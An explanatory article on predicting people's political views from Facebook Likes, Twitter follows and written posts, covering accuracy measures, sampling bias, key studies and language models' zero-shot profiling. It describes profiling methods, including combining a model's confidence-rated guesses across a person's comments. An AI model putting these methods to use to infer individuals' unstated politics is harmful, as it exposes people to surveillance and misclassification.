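# Inferring Political Views from Likes, Posts and Photos with AI

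## Political inference and how its accuracy is measured

Political inference is the prediction of a person's political views from material that does not state them, such as the pages they have liked on Facebook, their comments about cars or films, or their profile picture. Researchers call the records people leave by using digital services a "digital footprint". They call the wider practice of predicting unstated traits from disclosed ones "private-attribute inference".

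For years, the usual tool for inferring political views was a trained classifier, a statistical model fitted to data from many people whose politics the researchers already knew. General AI models don't require users to collect such data. A user can give a model a few posts and ask for a guess, which is known as zero-shot inference, and multimodal models accept pictures as well as text. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, argue that this has made profiling available to anyone who can write a simple prompt, not just data specialists. If they are right, the change could matter for privacy even if the predictions are no better than before. Facts that are public but scattered have some protection, called practical obscurity, because finding and combining them takes time and money, and a cheap tool could weaken that protection without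 being especially accurate.

### What counts as an inference

Someone who writes "I vote Green" in a profile has disclosed their politics, so a reader has nothing to infer. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) distinguished the data a service records from the information that can be predicted from them. Their example was a US retailer that predicted pregnancies from shopping records and mailed offers to the women concerned. The distinction is less clear for politics. A comment on abortion names no party but comes close to doing so, and predicting people's politics is easier in a study that keeps such comments than in one that removes them.

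Inferring a trait also differs from identifying a person. Facial recognition software usually compares two pictures to decide whether they show the same face. Kosinski (2021), in *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, used the same kind of software to compare each face with the average liberal and the average conservative face, which produces a guess about the person's politics but not their name. Re-identification links a nameless record or a pseudonymous account to a particular person. Combining the two is worse than either alone, because an inference about a pseudonymous account exposes nobody in particular until someone links the account to a name.

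The "politics" that a study infers may be political affiliation, meaning support for a party; ideology, meaning a position such as liberal or conservative; or a vote in a particular election. These usually go together in the United States, but a conservative can support the Democrats and a committed liberal can choose not to vote. Studies sometimes measure one and report another. Kosinski and colleagues took the words "liberal" and "conservative" from users' profiles but reported the result as distinguishing Democrats from Republicans. On the discussion site Reddit, Lee and colleagues treated well-received commenters in r/Conservative as Republicans and those in r/democrats as Democrats, so they inferred one group's party from an ideological forum and the other's from a party forum. *Parsimonious data*, a study of Facebook likes, predicts voting behaviour in a multiparty system, where knowing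 that someone leans left may still leave several parties they could vote for.

A study's label for each person is the answer it treats as true, and every accuracy figure measures how well predictions agree with those labels. The labels contain errors too. Kosinski points out that people describe themselves by comparison with those around them, so a self-described liberal in Mississippi might well identify as conservative after moving to Massachusetts.

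### The kinds of evidence

Most of what researchers know comes from comparing a model's predictions with the labels in labelled datasets of thousands or even a million people. These datasets can show that a person's digital footprint carries a political signal, but they are poor at showing where the signal comes from. Laboratory photographs help with this because everyone sits in the same light with the same expression, so a model cannot infer views from a person's choice of picture. Benchmarks compare several AI models on one fixed set of tasks, but the material may look little like a real person's account. Studies of volunteers who hand over their own data use material closer to real accounts.

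High accuracy in inferring political views would not by itself establish harm. Persuasion experiments test whether a message fitted to someone's traits or views persuades them more than a generic one. Records of government use show what officials collect. For example, IANS's *US expands social media checks for visas* (2026), a news agency report, says that the United States now requires foreign journalists and some professionals who apply for visas to make their profiles public. Wilkins's *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly* (2026) describes an investigation into the US immigration enforcement agency's plans, which included daily reports on negative references to the agency. Both concern what people post, and neither is evidence, on its own, that officials infer views people have left unstated.

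### AUC, F1 and correlation

A classifier typically produces a score for each person, say from 0 for "surely Republican" to 1 for "surely Democrat", and whoever uses it must choose a cut-off above which to call someone a Democrat. The AUC (short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve") avoids that choice. It is the chance that a random member of one group gets a higher score than a random member of the other:

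AUC = pairs in the right order ÷ all possible pairs

Suppose a model scores people on how likely they are to be Democrats, and gives two Democrats 0.9 and 0.4 and two Republicans 0.6 and 0.2. The AUC is the share of Democrat–Republican pairs in which the Democrat scores higher. Here that is three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. With a cut-off at 0.5, however, the model misclassifies one Democrat and one Republican, so its accuracy is only 50%.

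The F1 score, by contrast, depends on the calls a model makes once someone has set the cut-off. It combines precision, the share of flagged people who really belong to the group, with recall, the share of the group that the model flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A model with high recall but low precision, or the reverse, gets a low F1. If 5% of a population belongs to the group, a tool that flags everybody has a recall of 100% and a precision of 5%, and its F1 is about 0.10. Studies that sort people into two parties often compute an F1 for each party and average the two, which gives the macro F1. In the test by Lee and colleagues, which had roughly equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, random guessing would give a macro F1 of 0.5. Macro F1 and AUC therefore have the same chance level in such a test, but they measure different things, so a score of 0.65 on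 one is not equivalent to 0.65 on the other.

For numeric traits, researchers mostly report the correlation between predicted and actual values, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Kosinski and colleagues predicted age from Likes with a correlation of 0.75, and the personality trait of openness with one of 0.43. Correlation can also describe a two-group prediction, but it then depends on how common each group is. *Transforming the Area under the Normal Curve (AUC) into Cohen's d* (Salgado, 2018) gives a formula for converting AUC to a correlation. By this formula, an AUC of 0.85 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.59 when the groups are equal in size and about 0.30 when one of them makes up 5% of the population, although the model ranks people equally well in both cases.

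### From pairs to individuals

The best-known number in this field comes from the 2013 study of Likes. According to its abstract, the model distinguished "between Democrat and Republican in 85% of cases". The figure is an AUC, so the "cases" are pairs of users, one from each party, and the model ranks 85% of these pairs correctly. It does not mean that the model classifies 85 out of 100 people correctly.

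Sorting a pair of people is easier than judging one person, because the pair always contains one person from each group. How much easier depends on how the scores are spread. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a single number, Cohen's d, describes the gap between the groups. It is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. easystats' *Convert Standardized Differences to Common Language Effect Sizes*, a manual page for a set of statistical software packages, gives the two formulas needed, in which Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

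- Share of pairs in the right order (the AUC) = Φ(d ÷ √2)
- Share of individuals on the right side of a cut-off halfway between the groups = Φ(d ÷ 2)

An AUC of 0.85 implies a d of about 1.47. Half of that is about 0.73, and 77% of a standard bell curve lies below that value. So the model would classify about 77% of individuals correctly at a balanced cut-off, one that is wrong equally often in both groups. Kosinski reported an AUC of 0.72 from dating-site photographs, which implies a d of about 0.82 and about 66% of individuals classified correctly.

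These are approximations. The manual page for a related function, *p_superiority*, states the assumptions behind them (normal distributions of equal spread) and recommends other methods where they fail. Any such percentage also needs to be compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. In the Likes data, 65% of the users with a political label were liberals, so labeling everyone liberal would have been right 65% of the time.

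### When the targeted view is rare

Both figures so far treat the two groups alike, but anyone searching for people who hold a particular view is often looking for a small minority. The share of the population with the trait, called the base rate, can greatly change what a result means.

In a hypothetical population of one million people, 5% hold a targeted view, and a tool correctly classifies 77% of those who hold it and 77% of those who do not.

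| | Hold the view | Do not hold it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 38,500 | 218,500 | 257,000 |
| Not flagged | 11,500 | 731,500 | 743,000 |
| Total | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 15% of the flagged people hold the view. Most flags are wrong because people who don't hold the view outnumber those who do by nineteen to one. If half the population held it, the same tool would be right about 77% of the people it flagged. When only 5% hold it, the tool's F1 for the targeted group is about 0.25, although its AUC is still 0.85. Its overall accuracy is also lower than that of a tool that flagged no one, which would be right about 95% of the population.

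A stricter cut-off reduces the number of people wrongly flagged but misses more holders. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a cut-off that wrongly flagged only 1% of non-holders would flag about 9,700 people correctly and 9,500 wrongly, so each person flagged would have a roughly even chance of being a holder. The tool would miss about 40,000 of the 50,000 holders.

Whether 15% is good enough depends on the use. The view is three times as common on the list as in the population, and an advertiser might pay for that. An official who treated everyone on the list as holding the view would be wrong about 17 people in every 20, and those mistakes could be dangerous. Kosinski and colleagues warned in 2013 that even an incorrect prediction could threaten a person's freedom or life.

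### Who is left out of the sample

Reported accuracy also depends on which people a study includes. Many people are centrists, have no settled view, or do not know what to call themselves. A study that drops them and compares only people with clear labels uses an extreme-groups sample. Kosinski did this with dating-site data. He kept the self-declared liberals and conservatives, who made up about half of the site's users, and left out the 17% who had chosen "centrist" and the 26% who did not know.

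Psychologists have long used this design because it makes an effect easier to detect. In *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach*, Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005) simulated data with a known correlation, removed the middle third or the middle half, and measured the correlation again. It was higher almost every time, and it increased most for correlations of moderate size. Scores overlap most among people in the middle, so removing them widens the gap between the remaining groups. Preacher and colleagues accept the design for testing whether a linear relation exists, but object to using it to estimate the relation's strength in the population.

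Suppose a model's score has a correlation of 0.50 with people's position on a left–right scale, and both follow bell curves. The model then separates the left half of the population from the right half with an AUC of 0.73. If the test includes only the outermost quarter on each side, the same model's AUC rises to 0.84.

Selection bias can arise even when researchers don't deliberately exclude people in the political middle. People who announce a party or win approval in a partisan forum are unusual, and Lee and colleagues list this among the limits of their study.

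A systematic review by Hinds and Joinson (2018), *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, found 327 articles, published up to the autumn of 2018, that automatically predicted at least one of 14 attributes from digital footprints. Of these, 33 predicted political orientation. Twenty-five of the 33 used data from Twitter, and others used Facebook, blogs, the film site IMDb or the search engine Bing. Most of the models based their predictions on language. Ten of the Twitter and Facebook studies used a person's network of contacts, and a few used Likes.

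The labels varied as much as the data. Most studies sorted people into two, three or four classes. One placed people on a continuous scale based on the accounts they follow, and its estimates correlated strongly with offline voting records. Preotiuc-Pietro and colleagues asked people to rate themselves on a seven-point scale from very conservative to very liberal, and predicted those ratings with 22% to 27% accuracy. This is far below the accuracies in the 80s and 90s reported elsewhere, but random guessing would be right only 14% of the time with seven options, compared with 50% with two.

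In the review's most telling comparison, Cohen and Ruths tested classifiers on different groups of users on the same platform. The classifiers were 91% accurate for US politicians, 84% for users who stated their politics in their profiles, and 68% for users who mentioned politics often without declaring a side. Even that last group talked about politics more than most people do. Hinds and Joinson cite an estimate that fewer than 5% of Twitter members stated an affiliation, so studies that relied on such statements had tested their models on a small part of the public that was unusually easy to classify.

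Hinds and Joinson also found it hard to combine results across laboratories. Some articles gave a single accuracy figure without the number of correct and incorrect predictions in each group. Without those numbers, a reader cannot work out how well the same model would perform in a population where few people hold the targeted view.

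## Likes and follows: predictions from models trained on labelled users

In 2013, the pages that people liked on Facebook were public by default. Likes also resemble many other records. Kosinski and colleagues noted that liking a band gives much the same information as playing its songs online or searching for its name.

The 2013 study's 58,466 volunteers from the United States came from myPersonality, a Facebook app that gave people a personality questionnaire and showed them their scores. Users could also donate their Facebook data to research, and about 40% did (Stillwell and Kosinski, 2015, *myPersonality Project website*). The study's volunteers were about 26 years old on average, and 62% were women.

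### From Likes to a prediction

The researchers built a table with one row for each volunteer and one column for each of 55,814 Likes. A cell held 1 if the person had liked the item and 0 otherwise. Only about ten million of the table's 3.3 billion cells, or 0.3%, held a 1.

Such a sparse table is hard to use directly, because two people with the same politics may have no Likes in common. Singular-value decomposition (SVD) helps by finding Likes that tend to occur together. It rewrites the table M as a product of three others:

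M = U × Σ × Vᵀ

V holds each Like's weight on each component, Σ holds the size of each component (its singular value), and U holds each person's relative position. A person's score on a component is the sum of the weights of everything that person has liked. The components are ordered from largest to smallest, so an analyst can keep only the first few.

Here is a made-up example with four people and four Likes, keeping two components.

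| | Cycling | Jazz | Baking | Fishing | Score on component 1 | Score on component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.57 | 0.60 |
| Cara | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.57 | −0.60 |
| Dan | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 | −0.97 |
| *Weight on component 1* | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.37 | | |
| *Weight on component 2* | 0.60 | 0.37 | −0.37 | −0.60 | | |

Every Like has a positive weight on component 1, so a person's score on it mostly reflects how many things they have liked. Component 2 contrasts cycling and jazz with baking and fishing. This contrast comes only from which Likes occur together, not from any information about anyone's politics. The full decomposition has four components, with singular values of 2.62, 1.62, 0.62 and 0.38. Their squares add up to 10, the number of 1s in the table. The first two account for about 9.5 of that, so dropping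 the other two loses little.

Suppose one new person has liked only cycling and another only jazz. They share no likes in the original table, but they score 0.60 and 0.37 on component 2, which puts both on the same side as Ana and Ben.

Logistic regression then turns the scores, C₁ and C₂, into a probability:

P(liberal) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b₁C₁ + b₂C₂))

Researchers find the numbers a, b₁ and b₂ by fitting the formula to people whose politics they know. If Ana and Ben were liberals and Cara and Dan conservatives, b₂ would be positive. If b₂ were 2 and both a and b₁ were 0, the new cyclist would have a 77% probability of being liberal and the new jazz fan a 68% probability.

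Kosinski and colleagues kept 100 components for predicting politics. They tested the model by ten-fold cross-validation, in which they divided the labelled people into ten parts, fitted the model on nine and predicted the tenth, and repeated this until they had predicted every part. Only the regression needs labels, so they could derive the components from the Likes of all 58,466 volunteers, including the many whose politics they did not know.

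### The political result

The researchers had a political label for 9,752 people, about one volunteer in six. Likes separated the self-described liberals among them from the conservatives with an AUC of 0.85, although the researchers call the two groups Democrats and Republicans.

Politics was about as predictable as religion (0.82 for Christians against Muslims). It was less predictable than gender (0.93) or whether someone was African American or white (0.95), but much more predictable than whether a person's parents had separated (0.60). *Parsimonious data* cites another team that got an AUC of 0.80 from the same dataset, so the figure seems to depend somewhat on how the analyst builds the model.

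The reason Likes predict politics is less clear. People who liked the Hello Kitty brand were more likely to have Democratic views, but they were also more likely to be African American and were slightly younger than average. A model can use such a Like as a stand-in for race or age. The paper does not compare its political predictions with ones based on age, gender and ethnicity alone, so it cannot show how much Likes add to that demographic information.

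To see how accuracy depends on the number of Likes, the researchers took 500 users with at least 300 Likes each and made predictions from random subsets of 1 to 300 Likes. Even one random Like gave a prediction noticeably better than chance, and each further Like helped, but by less and less. The researchers plotted these results for gender, age and openness, but not for politics. The typical volunteer had 68 Likes, far fewer than these 500 users.

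The best-known finding about innocuous Likes concerns sexual orientation, not politics. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, such as "Gay Marriage", so the predictions relied on popular but individually weak signals, such as Likes for "Britney Spears" and "Desperate Housewives". This may not hold for politics. The paper's example of a Like clearly related to being a Democrat is "Barack Obama", a very popular page, and the paper doesn't report how many liberals or conservatives had openly political Likes.

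### The forecasts

Kosinski and colleagues drew wider conclusions from these results. Their wording was cautious, but each conclusion can be restated as a testable claim.

| Forecast | Basis in the 2013 paper | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Other records, such as searches, browsing and purchases, will work as well | An argument from their similarity to Likes | Much weaker predictions from those records |
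| More records help, with diminishing returns | The curves for gender, age and openness | Accuracy that stays flat or keeps climbing at the same rate |
| Innocuous items are enough for a prediction | The rarity of explicitly gay Likes | Accuracy no better than guessing without explicit items |
| Avoiding explicit content does not protect a person | The rarity of explicitly gay Likes | A large fall in accuracy for people who avoid it |

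A model could still beat guessing using only innocuous Likes, even if removing explicitly political ones made it much less accurate. Avoiding political pages would then give someone real but partial protection. The 2013 study didn't test this directly by removing the explicit Likes and running the model again.

The researchers also expected that other traits would prove predictable "given appropriate training data", which assumes that someone first collects the labels.

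### Party choice in Denmark

*Parsimonious data*, a 2017 study by Jakob Bæk Kristensen and colleagues, addressed the harder problem of predicting which of the nine parties in the Danish parliament a person would vote for. The researchers used only likes on Facebook posts by parties and politicians.

A survey company asked 3,050 randomly selected Danes how they would vote and whether they would share their public Facebook ID. The researchers obtained IDs for 1,216 people, of whom 659 had liked a political post since January 2015 and would vote for one of the nine parties. The researchers fitted a version of logistic regression that handles more than two outcomes. For comparison, they fitted the same kind of model to survey answers about people's backgrounds, values and opinions on current issues.

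| Information used | Correct party | Correct side, left or right |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | 35.8% | 80.3% |
| Latest political like | 43.9% | 81.3% |
| All political likes | 60.9% | 90.1% |
| All political likes, only people with seven or more | 70.8% | 96% |

Picking a party at random would be right 11% of the time, and always naming the largest party would be right more often. Predictions from a single like were right well over 11% of the time. They were better than predictions from the survey answers at identifying the party, and as good at telling left from right.

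Accuracy rose from 43.9% with one like per person to 60.9% with all their likes. Both figures cover the same 659 people, so the rise supports the forecast that more records help. The further rise to 70.8% is weaker evidence because it excludes everyone with fewer than seven likes, and people who like many political posts may have firmer loyalties. Raising the minimum above seven added little accuracy, which fits the forecast of diminishing returns.

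Kristensen and colleagues argue that a few well-chosen records can predict political views as well as hundreds of mixed ones. Their model separated left from right with an AUC of 0.80 from a single like, close to the 0.85 that Kosinski and colleagues got from people's whole collections of Likes. Kristensen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is loose. Everyone in the Danish test had publicly liked a politician's post, while the American volunteers included people who may never have liked anything political. The Danish method also covers fewer people, because it gives no prediction for anyone who hasn't liked such a post. About 1.3 million Danes, 23% of the population, had liked at least one.

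The Danish team also tried predicting, without a fitted model, whichever party a person had liked most often. This was right for 64% of the 468 people with at least seven likes, compared with 70.8% for the trained model. It was right for 91% of the 153 who had given at least 80% of their likes to one party. So labelled examples add fairly little when the records are openly political, because anyone who knows which politician belongs to which party can make a good guess. Labels should matter more for Likes such as Hello Kitty, where the connection to politics isn't obvious.

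### Ideology from the accounts people follow

Twitter (now X) offered a different record, the list of accounts each user follows. Barberá (2015), in *Birds of the Same Feather Tweet Together*, used it to place politicians and ordinary users on one ideological scale. The method assumes that people prefer to follow political accounts whose views are close to their own:

P(user i follows account j) = logistic(αⱼ + βᵢ − γ(θᵢ − φⱼ)²)

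Here logistic(x) is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), the same curve as in the regression for Likes. θᵢ is the user's position on the scale and φⱼ is the account's. αⱼ allows for famous accounts having more followers, βᵢ allows for some users being more interested in politics, and γ sets how much the distance between the two positions matters.

Suppose α and β are 0 and γ is 1. A user at −1 would have a 50% chance of following an account at −1 and a 2% chance of following an account at +1. A user at 0 would have a 27% chance of following either. Estimation works backwards from the observed follows to find the positions that best explain them, first for the political accounts and then for each user.

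For this model, Barberá chose a list of political accounts (318 in the United States, including members of Congress, parties and news outlets) and used the politicians' parties to set which end of the scale was left. Strictly speaking, the model does not learn from labelled users, because Barberá used labels for ordinary users only afterwards, as a check.

Barberá matched 2,707 American Twitter users by name and place to records of campaign donations. Among users the method placed to the left of the median voter, 98% had given to Democratic candidates, and 90% of those it placed to the right had given to Republicans. In Ohio, it placed most registered Republicans to the right of most registered Democrats. These checks are stronger than a comparison with profile descriptions, because donations and party registration happen outside Twitter. But donors are unusually partisan, so the donation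 figures probably overstate how well the method would sort ordinary users.

The method was less precise within parties and outside the United States. Its estimates correlated at about 0.95 with positions based on votes across all members of Congress, but at 0.55 among Republicans and 0.61 among Democrats. Barberá also applied the method to five European countries and compared the order of the parties with expert surveys. It placed most parties roughly where the experts did, but Britain's Liberal Democrats almost overlapped with the Conservatives, and two Dutch parties appeared closer to the centre than in the surveys. One likely reason is that a single left–right scale summarises politics poorly in countries where economic and social views don't go together. Barberá checked the estimates for individual users only in the United States.

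Models could predict users' political views from both follows and likes on politicians' posts, so the 2013 forecast about other records held for two more kinds of data. Both studies used only records that were already political, so neither tested innocuous ones.

### Whose politics the models could predict

All three studies used highly selected samples. The American volunteers had chosen to take a personality quiz and donate their data, and the Danes had agreed to share their Facebook IDs. Barberá kept only active users who followed at least three political accounts, rather than asking for volunteers. American users also had to have mentioned Obama or Romney at least three times before the 2012 election. These filters, which also removed spam accounts and people living abroad, reduced 32.9 million followers of American political accounts to 301,537.

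Another problem with the study of Likes is that it took its political labels from a field in people's Facebook profiles, so everyone in the political test had already stated their views there. People who keep their politics private have the most to lose from a correct prediction, and they may like different things. The Danish study is better in this respect because it took its labels from survey answers, but all its subjects had publicly liked political posts.

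Each study also covers one period. A model fitted to Likes from around 2010 reflects what liking a band or a brand meant then, but audiences change. A senator who becomes president will gain followers from every side, so following that account will become weaker evidence of a person's views. To keep such a model accurate, someone would have to collect new records and, for Likes, new labels.

### How outsiders lost access to Likes

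Collecting that data has become much harder. myPersonality closed in 2012, after six million people had taken its questionnaires, but Stillwell and Kosinski kept sharing the data, without names, with other academics until April 2018. One academic had put login details in a public file on the code-sharing website GitHub. VICE News reported that data on three million people had been available online for four years, and that it was easy to connect people with their test results.

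Facebook suspended myPersonality that April and banned it in August. In *An Update on Our App Investigation*, Archibong (2018) wrote on Facebook's behalf that the app had not agreed to an audit and had shared information with researchers and companies under only limited protections. Stillwell and Kosinski say they never shared users' data for commercial purposes.

Facebook had meanwhile restricted access to Likes. According to Stillwell and Kosinski, it made page Likes private by default soon after the 2013 paper, and they believe their work contributed to the change. In April 2018, during the scandal over the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, Facebook announced in *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook* (Schroepfer, 2018) that every app would need its approval, under strict requirements, to read Likes. Apps also lost open access to posts and comments on public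 pages. The Danish study had depended on similar access.

The labels became harder to get too. Archibong (2018) explained in *API and Other Platform Product Changes* that, from the same month, apps requesting a user's political views would receive an empty response. Engadget's *Facebook will remove political and religious views from profiles on December 1st* (2022) reported that the company was dropping the field. By then the quiz was also a problem, since O'Neil (2019) had warned in *API Updates and Important Changes* that Facebook might not permit apps "with minimal utility, such as personality quizzes". A researcher who wanted to repeat the 2013 study would now have trouble getting the volunteers, the Likes or the labels.

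Meta (2021), Facebook's parent company, also said that from January 2022 it would remove advertisers' options for targeting people by their interest in causes, organisations or public figures related to political affiliation. Le and Lin (2025), in *Platform Evolution*, announced that Facebook would discontinue the Like button on outside websites from February 2026, removing one way for people to create new Likes.

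Meta still lists a permission that lets apps read every page a user has liked. The user must consent, Meta must approve the app, and Meta allows only narrow uses, such as matching people on a dating app or helping parents monitor a child's account.

X made a similar change in June 2024. Fortune's *Elon Musk’s X will no longer let you see who ‘liked’ your posts* (2024) reported that users can still see which posts they have liked and who has liked their own posts, but no other likes. The change did not affect the lists of followed accounts that Barberá had used.

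These restrictions apply to outsiders. Facebook and X still hold their users' likes and can learn from them. When X made likes private, it also encouraged people to like more posts to improve the feed it chose for them.

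## Written posts: from trained classifiers to language models

Outsiders can no longer easily collect people's Likes, but many people still post public comments. Researchers were predicting people's politics from such text long before language models could, and by 2012 at least two teams had reported accuracies above 90% on Twitter. *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter* (Cohen and Ruths, 2013) tested whether those results would hold for ordinary users. Ruths had co-written one of the earlier papers.

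### Politicians, partisans and ordinary users

Cohen and Ruths compared three groups of Americans on Twitter: 397 politicians, 1,837 people who stated a party or ideology in their profiles, and 262 "modest" users who declared neither but sometimes mentioned politics. Their trained classifier relied mainly on words and hashtags. As Hinds and Joinson noted, its accuracy fell from 91% for politicians to 68% for the modest users. The 68% is less impressive than it looks because 157 of the 262 modest users were Democrats, so calling all of them Democrats would have been right 60% of the time.

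To find the modest users, the researchers began with 10,000 randomly chosen users and looked for tweets with political hashtags that both parties used about equally, because partisan hashtags would have picked out people who were easy to classify. Five crowd workers then read up to ten of these tweets from each of 1,500 users, and a user entered the dataset only if at least three workers agreed on a party. About 3% of the original 10,000 qualified. The group meant to represent ordinary users was therefore still limited to people whose party preference human readers could infer from their tweets.

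Republicans and Democrats in this group also wrote about much the same things. Cohen and Ruths measured a 61% overlap between the topics of the two parties' modest users, compared with 37% for politicians. The politicians' most common hashtag, #obama, ranked 568th among modest users.

A classifier trained on one group did badly on the others. Cohen and Ruths write that the classifier trained on politicians was right about only 11% of modest users, but their results table gives between 54% and 72% for every test of a classifier on a different group. The table is more plausible, because a two-party classifier that was right 11% of the time would be right 89% of the time if its answers were reversed.

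In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Preoţiuc-Pietro, Liu and colleagues (2017) objected that the crowd workers' labels might be wrong, so they asked people to rate their own ideology on a seven-point scale. They recruited 3,938 American Twitter users through a survey company and collected up to 3,200 tweets from each. For comparison, they collected tweets from 13,651 overt partisans, who followed all four well-known politicians chosen from one side and none of the four chosen from the other.

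The table gives the AUC of a classifier that used only political words. The last column converts this AUC into the share of people classified correctly, assuming the scores follow bell curves.

| Groups compared | AUC | Approximate share of individuals correct |
|---|---|---|
| Overt partisans | 0.97 | 91% |
| Very conservative and very liberal | 0.79 | 71% |
| Conservative and liberal | 0.68 | 63% |
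| Moderately conservative and moderately liberal | 0.59 | 56% |

For people with moderate leanings, the classifier was only slightly better than chance, partly because they wrote little about politics. Political terms made up nearly 3% of the words that overt partisans tweeted, about 0.8% for people at either end of the survey scale, and under 0.4% for those in the middle. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues concluded that the very high accuracies in earlier work came from how researchers had chosen their users. On the full seven-point scale, their best accuracy was 27.6%, only eight percentage points better than always guessing the most common category.

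Non-political words also gave some indication of users' views. Very conservative users wrote more about religion and family, for example. But even the most informative group of words, which included "god", "thankful" and "pray", had a correlation of only 0.25 with being very conservative rather than very liberal.

### Why a language model needs no labelled set

A clue is useful if people on one side are more likely to write it than people on the other:

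odds of being Republican after the clue = odds before × (share of Republicans who would write it ÷ share of Democrats who would)

Suppose 30% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats mention fishing, a ratio of 1.5. If we start with a 50% estimate that someone is a Republican, learning that they mention fishing would raise it to 60%. A second, unrelated clue of the same strength would raise it to 69%.

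A trained classifier needs labelled data from people whose politics are known to estimate these ratios. Developers train a language model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, much of it written by people describing one another's towns, cars, music and opinions. Predicting such text well requires rough knowledge of which of these go together. The model has therefore already picked up much of the information that a classifier would have to get from labelled people, though it does not explicitly carry out the calculation above. This largely removes the need for labelled training data that Kosinski and colleagues assumed in 2013.

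Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, looked for this knowledge inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta that anyone can download. Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and first asked the model for the author's party, one tweet at a time, which it got right 64.4% of the time. Tam then recorded the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, and fitted a logistic regression to them. This "probe" separated Republican from Democratic tweets with an AUC of 0.945.

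The two results differ partly because accuracy and AUC are different scales and because, as Tam notes, many of the tweets have no partisan content. The probe also learned from tweets with known parties, so it is a trained classifier with unusually good inputs. Someone who just asks the model a question cannot expect the same performance. Members of Congress are also the easiest people to classify, as Cohen and Ruths found.

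Reading a political statement is easier still. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) used a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, to place posts on a left–right scale. In tests on two sets of explicitly political statements, the model was right 98% and 84.5% of the time. These figures don't measure how well it would infer the politics of someone who had made no such statement.

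### The first broad test, without politics

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, ran the first comprehensive test of whether language models could infer personal traits from ordinary writing. They gave nine models 520 random Reddit profiles, with a total of 5,814 comments written between 2012 and early 2016. The test covered age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income, but not political views.

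GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had the right answer as its first guess 85.5% of the time and among its top three guesses 95.2% of the time. It was most accurate for sex (97.8%) and least accurate for income (62.5%). Knowledge from its training text helped it make these guesses. For example, when a user complained about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, GPT-4 inferred that they lived in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

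The researchers made the labels themselves by reading the profiles, which took about 112 hours. They could see which forum each comment came from and use search engines for the harder cases, while the models had only the comments. But they labeled a trait only if they could infer it, and the main test kept only labels they were "quite certain" of. The 85.5% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful readers about traits that the text revealed, not the share of a random Reddit user's traits it could infer.

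### Party from debates and Reddit comments

In March 2026 Lee and colleagues published a direct test for politics, using two websites. On Debate.org, where pairs of users argued for and against a proposition, they found 1,776 self-described Republicans and 1,735 self-described Democrats who had written in 18,602 debates between 2007 and 2018. The debates were divided into 23 categories, and the researchers treated everything outside "Politics" as general text.

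Reddit has no field for a user's party, so the researchers based their labels on the forums r/Conservative and r/democrats. They kept people whose comments on the most popular posts there had a positive average score, and randomly picked 1,000 from each forum. They then gathered up to 100 recent comments by each person from across Reddit, excluding those two forums. After further filtering, 993 people labelled Republican and 999 labelled Democrat remained.

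To check the Reddit labels, five of the researchers read 50 comments from the two forums, along with the post titles, and guessed each writer's party. Their guesses matched the labels 85% of the time on average, and the majority guess matched 92% of the time. This suggests that most comments did sound like the forum they came from, but it is weaker evidence of the users' actual party, because nobody asked them which party they supported.

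The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B one text at a time, each containing everything a person had written in one Debate.org debate or one Reddit forum. Each model had to choose a party and rate its confidence from 1 to 5. GPT-4o gave a usable answer for 96% of the Debate.org texts and 97% of the Reddit texts, so it rarely refused. Llama-3.1-8B often got the answer format wrong until the researchers added sample answers, so its test was not strictly zero-shot.

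Single texts gave fairly weak predictions. GPT-4o had a macro F1 of 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit, and Llama-3.1-8B had 0.619 and 0.534, where guessing would give 0.5. But GPT-4o's F1 was above 0.8 on the texts where it rated its confidence highest, and close to guessing where it rated its confidence lowest.

### Combining many weak guesses

Someone profiling a person would usually have more than one text to work with, and a model's guesses from those texts can disagree. Lee and colleagues compared three ways of combining the guesses.

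| Text | Guess | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Republican | 1 |
| 2 | Republican | 1 |
| 3 | Republican | 2 |
| 4 | Democrat | 5 |

A majority vote says Republican, by three to one. The confidence-weighted method counts a Republican guess as 1 and a Democratic guess as 0, and averages them by confidence:

(1×1 + 1×1 + 2×1 + 5×0) ÷ (1 + 1 + 2 + 5) = 4 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.44

The result is below 0.5, so this method's answer is Democrat. The maximum-confidence method uses a majority vote among only the texts with the highest rating. Here that is just the fourth text, and the answer is again Democrat.

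Majority voting improved predictions much less than it would have if the model's mistakes on different texts were independent. In that case, a model that was right about each text 60% of the time would be right about 83% of the time after a vote over 21 texts, which is roughly the number of general texts per person in the Reddit data. In a follow-up test on half the Reddit users, after the researchers had removed texts that looked political, majority voting raised GPT-4o's F1 only from 0.578 to 0.613. The maximum-confidence method raised it to 0.722.

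A likely reason is that a model's mistakes are not independent. If it tends to predict the same party whenever a text has no political clue, more such texts repeat the error, and a dozen comments about recipes can outweigh one about gun control. The confidence ratings let the method ignore comments without political clues.

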